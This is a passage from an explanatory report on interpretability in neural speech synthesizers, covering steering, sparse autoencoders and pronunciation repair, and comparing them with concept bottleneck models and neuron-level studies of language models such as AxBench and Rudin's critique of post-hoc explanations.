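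With F5-TTS, an automatic measure of similarity to real emotional speech rose from 0.06 to 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The word error rate rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, and speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Listeners gave the systems between 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5 for how well the strength of the emotion matched the requested strength. Users can therefore choose degrees of sadness without relying on words such as "slightly", but raising the strength from 2 to 3 could make the speech unintelligible.

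*Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) applies the same idea to accents. When the sample voice has an accent, the program subtracts an accent direction from the activity at one layer.

Vigneaux and Cole's work on intonation is closer to what a person who speaks through a device might want. They first tried 18 written style tags in S2, including "questioning" and "very uncertain", but none made the pitch rise. They then computed a direction from recordings of people imitating rising and falling melodies. Steering with it changed between 56% and 72% of the recordings from a statement's melody to a question's or the reverse, with little loss of predicted naturalness.

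Steering often produced the wrong melody. Most of the statements steered towards a rise ended on a high, level pitch, and only 11% in CSM and 1% in S2 matched the rise in the human recordings. In a small pilot, 43 statements were steered towards a fall-rise, which English speakers often use to express reservation. At the best steering strength, about a quarter had a melody closest to a fall-rise. There was no formal listening test, so it is unclear whether these statements would sound doubtful.

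### Thousands of rarely active features

All these methods require a person to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list what a layer represents without doing that. It re-expresses the layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, called a feature, and each z says how active that feature is. There are thousands of features, but the program allows only a few dozen to be active at once. The hope is that each will then stand for one recognizable thing, such as laughter. A person, or another AI model, still has to name the features afterwards by examining the text or sounds that activate them.

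Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on CosyVoice3, allowing 50 to be active at a time. Gemini named each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, one-second clips of sound, or both, depending on the feature. To check the names, Gemini rated how well each matched further examples of the same kind, only some of which had activated the feature. Names for text features scored 0.92, but those for sound features scored only 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the same model to write and check the names may have inflated both scores.

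Some features clearly controlled the speech. Turning up one raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Adjusting another in one direction raised the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.63 to 0.94, and adjusting it in the other lowered it to 0.06. A third lengthened the average voiced duration from 4.0 to 10.6 seconds or shortened it to 2.8. The main results include no naturalness ratings, so it is unclear how natural the speech sounded after such large changes.

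Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, looked for features linked to emotion in IndexTTS2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 56,000 generated utterances, then chose features that were active more often in emotional speech than in neutral speech with the same words and voice. Turning up one feature raised F0 by an average of 23 hertz without significantly changing the duration. It also made the speech louder and brighter, so it would be a poor way to control pitch in an experiment.

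For each emotion, Du and colleagues turned up the six most selective features together. They compared this with steering by average differences and with turning up six random features:

| Method | Similarity to angry speech, automatic | Emotion, rated by listeners (0–5) | Naturalness, rated by listeners (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen features | 0.912 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Average difference | 0.910 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
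| Six random features | 0.892 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

Random features did almost as well as the chosen ones on the automatic measure, but the 20 listeners heard a large difference. Studies that rely only on automatic measures of emotion could therefore be misleading. The chosen features had only a small advantage over the average difference, which is much simpler to compute. Their main benefit is that a person can examine each of the six separately.

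### Recognizers and codecs

Other studies examine networks that take speech as input, and their results may not apply to synthesizers. Whisper, a speech recognizer, sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that intervening on one of 640 attention heads suppressed 78.1% of these repetitions in a test on 102 recordings chosen because they tended to cause the error. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that models that answer questions about recordings represent prosody internally but use it too little.

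Many synthesizers include codecs, but most of this research on codecs is about reading them rather than controlling them. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier can still recognize American and British accents after a sparse autoencoder has re-expressed the codec's numbers. It often can, but the researchers did not change any features and listen to the result, so the study has the same limitation as a probe. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links features to pitch, loudness and timbre with simple formulas.

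### Can anyone trace a mispronounced word?

Engineers can now repair a mispronounced word inside some neural synthesizers, but in a rule-based system they could also trace the mistake to the rule that caused it. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) explains that errors in the network that predicts the sound are usually subtler than errors in text analysis and less confined to one place in the speech. They can also come from the training data. For instance, if a transcript doesn't match its recording, the voice may slur or mispronounce words.

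*SonoEdit* (2026) looks for the layers that convert spelling into sound by changing internal activity and checking the pronunciation. It then changes the weights there to correct a word. Roughly, if W is a table of weights, k* is the activity for the mispronounced word and v* is the output that would give the right pronunciation, the method looks for a change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k* = v*, but Δk = 0 for ordinary speech

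The paper concludes that the correction can't affect anything else. That guarantee seems too strong, because it depends on how well the ordinary speech used in the calculation represents everything the model might later synthesize.

*SpeechSplice* (2026) corrects a word's pronunciation without changing the model's weights, by replacing the numbers that the text encoder passes to the rest of the synthesizer. The paper tests ten public systems in 17 combinations of model and language. In its listening tests, native speakers heard the intended pronunciation in at least 98.6% of judgments, and a separate test found no significant loss of naturalness. The replacement is less reliable in systems that put text and speech into a single sequence, such as CosyVoice2.

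A successful replacement also helps locate the fault, since it shows that the later parts of the system can pronounce the word correctly given suitable input. It doesn't explain why the encoder produced unsuitable input. Each word needs its own correction, so the repair is more like a dictionary entry than one of Klatt's rules.

The best attempt to find a cause looks at the training data instead of the network. *Quantifying and Bridging the Spoken–Written Vocabulary Gap in Japanese TTS* (2026) starts with 500 words that a Japanese system misread in all three test sentences. After further training on speech with many more examples of such words, the system read 381 of them correctly every time. But it began to misread five other words that it had previously read correctly. One was 不味, which it should have read as "fumi" but now read as "mazu". The same characters are read "mazu" in a common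 adjective meaning "bad-tasting", which occurs more than a thousand times in the new data.

That explanation is convincing, and it suggests that adding more examples of "fumi" would fix the error. To confirm it, someone would have to remove the adjective from the data, retrain the system and see whether the error disappears. The paper's error analysis doesn't report such a test.

Skipped and repeated words are harder to explain. Some attention heads in CosyVoice2 shift their weights forward through the text as the model generates speech, so Wang, Du and colleagues assume that these heads matter most for keeping the speech aligned with the text. But *AlignDPO* found that hallucinations did not decrease steadily as the heads' attention became more focused. Blurred attention may therefore be a symptom of some errors rather than their cause.

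No published study seems to have traced an unwanted change of voice to its cause, though the tools to try exist. Researchers could record the activity of Qwen3-TTS during a reading where the voice switches to another speaker and during one where it doesn't. They could then copy activity from the good reading into the bad one, one layer at a time, until the switch disappeared. This would show where in the network the change began, but they might still need to search the training data to find out why.

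## What does the speech case show about interpretability in other systems?

The history of speech synthesis suggests four lessons that might hold for other neural networks:

- A system can reproduce its data well even if its parts don't mean what their labels say.
- Controls with a clear meaning usually need labels or built-in structure.
- Settings that a person can read may depend on a network that nobody can.
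- The cost of interpretability in quality isn't fixed, and better design can lower it.

Researchers who work on images and text have tested similar ideas. They did not study speech, so the comparisons with speech here are this report's inferences.

### Right answers from mislabelled parts

When ARIS was trained without its formant loss, it copied speech just as well, but its F2 setting no longer controlled F2. Concept bottleneck models, which mostly classify images, can have a similar fault.

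Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. An ordinary network goes straight from the image to the grade. Theirs first estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap in the joint, and then works out the grade from those ten numbers alone:

grade = f( g(image) )

Here g is the network that estimates the concepts, and f is a smaller network that turns those estimates into a grade. A radiologist who thinks that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change the estimate for it and see how the grade changes. As in a formant synthesizer, a person can read and change the same number. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimates with the true values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

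This works only if each number carries its own concept and nothing else. Researchers call the failure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates it with an artificial task that has two concepts, A and B, where the right answer is "yes" if either is present. A model might produce these numbers for A:

| A present? | B present? | Model's number for A |
|---|---|---|
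| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes or no | 0.9 |

If we read a number below 0.5 as "absent", the model is always right about A. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 also reveals B, so f can get the answer from the number for A alone. If the model wrongly detects B and a person corrects the error, the number for A may still be 0.3, so the answer may stay "yes".

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. A developer who judged ARIS only by its copies would have had the same trouble detecting its fault. Measuring the formants exposed that fault, but leakage may be even harder to notice because the numbers for A pass an accuracy check.

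Changing the numbers is a better test. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with too little weight on the concepts, replacing its concept estimates with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.

Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, so a sensible-looking name for one of their features is weak evidence of what the feature does. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Du and colleagues made such a comparison in speech when they tested random features.

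### Do meaningful controls need labels?

Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee meaningful controls. Their theorem doesn't cover how much labels help in practice, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured this for language models.

They compared ways of making two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model, bring a given concept into its answers. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts, and the methods that needed labels could learn from 144 labelled examples of each. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is

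3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A model that answers every question by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore does badly.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance of ranking a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

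| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled examples to select a sparse autoencoder's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. But selecting features this way did not improve steering, and the probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the autoencoder. Verdini's and Vigneaux's teams found the same gap between detection and control in speech models.

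Two later papers argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly partly because Wu and colleagues used the wrong features. Many features respond to a concept in the text the model reads but don't make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) keeps only features with a strong effect on the output. In the larger Gemma model, this method scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench.

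That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The paper's repeat of the original test, without the filter, already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, whereas the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went back to labels written by people. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched these tags to features that were active in the posts and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a common way to retrain a model with less compute. Steering still did worse than prompting.

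The autoencoder found useful features without labels, but people's labels were better than automatic ones at describing what the features did. Similarly, with the style tokens and Henter's emotion codes, the network found the groups and a person had to work out which was which.

### Meaningful units that nobody designed

Recent work on neurons is the strongest evidence against the idea that meaningful parts need labels or deliberate design. A neuron here is a single number inside a network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate such mixed responses.

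*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

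Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). A language model given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

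*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely (the software is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

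These neurons can also be used to control a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, without further training. However, the neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of this contradicts Locatello's theorem, which only rules out a guarantee of a good result. The network's design may also supply some of the structure. A language model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes, as in the example of pitch and speaking rate, would change what the network computes. That could favour some directions over others even though nobody chose them for their meaning. This is only a possible explanation, and a speech network with the same kind of neurons need not have one for F2.

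Even if individual neurons are readable, there may also be too many of them to give a readable model. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

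inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and counted the neurons that had to stay on. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Klatt's program changed at most 20 parameters during a sentence. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which its writers plan to do next.

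### Readable numbers from an unreadable network

A concept bottleneck makes only part of a model readable. A radiologist can see that the x-ray model reported a bone spur, but g, the part that detects the spur, is an ordinary image network, so she can't see how it did so. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used tools that trace an output back to parts of the image, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The network may be inferring a concept from other features that tend to occur with it.

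FastSpeech 2 has the same limitation, because an engineer can correct a predicted pitch but can't say why the predictor produced it. Such an interface is still useful because it shows which half of the system is at fault, and the correction works even without that explanation.

The correction stops working if the rest of the network can get the same information elsewhere, as WaveNet did when it took its pitch from the mel spectrogram instead of the F0 curve. Koh and colleagues warn of the same problem in concept bottlenecks. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer may add a direct connection from the image to the answer, but that connection may also carry information about the listed concepts, so nobody can cleanly change one of them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats such bypasses as a direct route for information to reach the prediction.

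A model that bypasses its concepts can score very well on a measure of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and an energy-based version scored 0.002. According to the paper, the second model scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts hold almost no extra information about the answer.

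Some explanations come from a separate model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to training a simple model to imitate a complicated one and then presenting it as an explanation of the original. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong for some cases, and the user may not know which.

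A simple model can closely match another model's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so the simple model could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin advises making the decision itself with a model that people can read.

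### What does interpretability cost?

Rudin argues that following that advice doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but according to Rudin, three simple rules based on age and number of past crimes predict new arrests equally well.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped much more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

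Formant synthesizers were far more readable than their successors and sounded far worse, which seems to count against Rudin's claim. But that claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. A recording or a photograph is a long list of samples or pixels, so someone first has to find the meaningful quantities in it. Rudin says that even for images, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

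Koh and colleagues' results support this in part. Besides the x-ray model, they built one that identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| Model | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

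Interpretability did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It did reduce accuracy somewhat on the birds, by an amount that depended on the training. Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to improve the final answer, which may also encourage leakage. Some of the accuracy that joint training recovers could therefore come from information the concepts were not supposed to carry.

Another of their tests is consistent with this. The jointly trained bird model passed unrestricted scores from g to f. When Koh and colleagues made it pass probabilities instead, its error rate rose to 22.4%, but correcting the concepts by hand worked better. They suspect that the probabilities made training harder, so leakage is not the only possible explanation.

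The history of concept bottlenecks also resembles that of speech synthesis. Koh and colleagues say that researchers were already classifying faces and animals through named attributes in 2009. End-to-end networks then became more accurate than those systems, which created the impression of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Concept bottlenecks closed much of the gap by using neural networks too, as ARIS and HiFi-Glot did to bring back formants.

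Another drawback, listed in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, is the need for labelled concepts. Radiologists had to assess the ten concepts in the training x-rays before the model could learn them. However, good concepts can reduce the amount of data needed, and one version of the x-ray model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the images. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) says that models trained on images and text have since removed the need to label every example. Those models learned from captions, so people still supplied many of the words, but not specifically for this purpose.

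Cammarata describes a case where interpretability improved as a side effect of changes meant to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to understand. After these ordinary improvements to the architecture, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them, with the same network size and training data.

### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

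Speech researchers had an accepted physical theory, the source-filter model, before they had neural networks. It gave them a short list of quantities to look for, and programs such as Praat could check whether the output had the requested values. Knee x-rays are similar, because radiologists already use the ten concepts to decide the grade. Rudin includes physical constraints among the ways to make a model interpretable, but also says that interpretability depends on the field and cannot have an all-purpose definition.

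Reasoning in a language model has no agreed equivalent of F0 and the formants. Wu and colleagues say that this makes sparse autoencoders hard to evaluate, because nobody has a correct list of features to compare with the ones an autoencoder finds. A researcher can ask ARIS for an F2 of 1,700 hertz and measure the result. A researcher who finds a feature labelled "uncertainty" in a language model has no unit for specifying how much uncertainty to produce, and no instrument to show whether the model became more uncertain or only used words like "perhaps".

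AxBench uses another language model to judge the results, and this model makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of zero to some texts that fully matched the requested concept. Praat makes mistakes too, but researchers can estimate their size by correcting some of the formant measurements by hand. People can also check whether a text is about baseball, but they would find it much harder to check whether a feature represents a plan to mislead someone.

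The best method of control may also differ between language and speech models. In AxBench, prompting a language model worked better than every tested method of steering it, which means changing its internal activity. In Vigneaux and Cole's study of intonation, steering worked better than written style tags. One likely reason is that language models learn from a great deal of text about topics such as baseball, whereas few speech recordings come with a precise description of their pitch.

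People also want different things from the two kinds of explanation. A phonetician mostly needs the next sound to have the right F2 and can measure it before playing it to anyone. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that early researchers hoped interpretability would help them anticipate harmful behaviour in language models before it appeared in use. Anticipating such behaviour takes more than measuring answers a model has already given.

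A neuron's description may not be enough either, because it summarizes only the text someone has examined. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare, separate role involving tornadoes. A description based on too little text could miss that role. Klatt's equations for a resonator, by contrast, give its frequency for every permitted setting, including ones nobody has tried.
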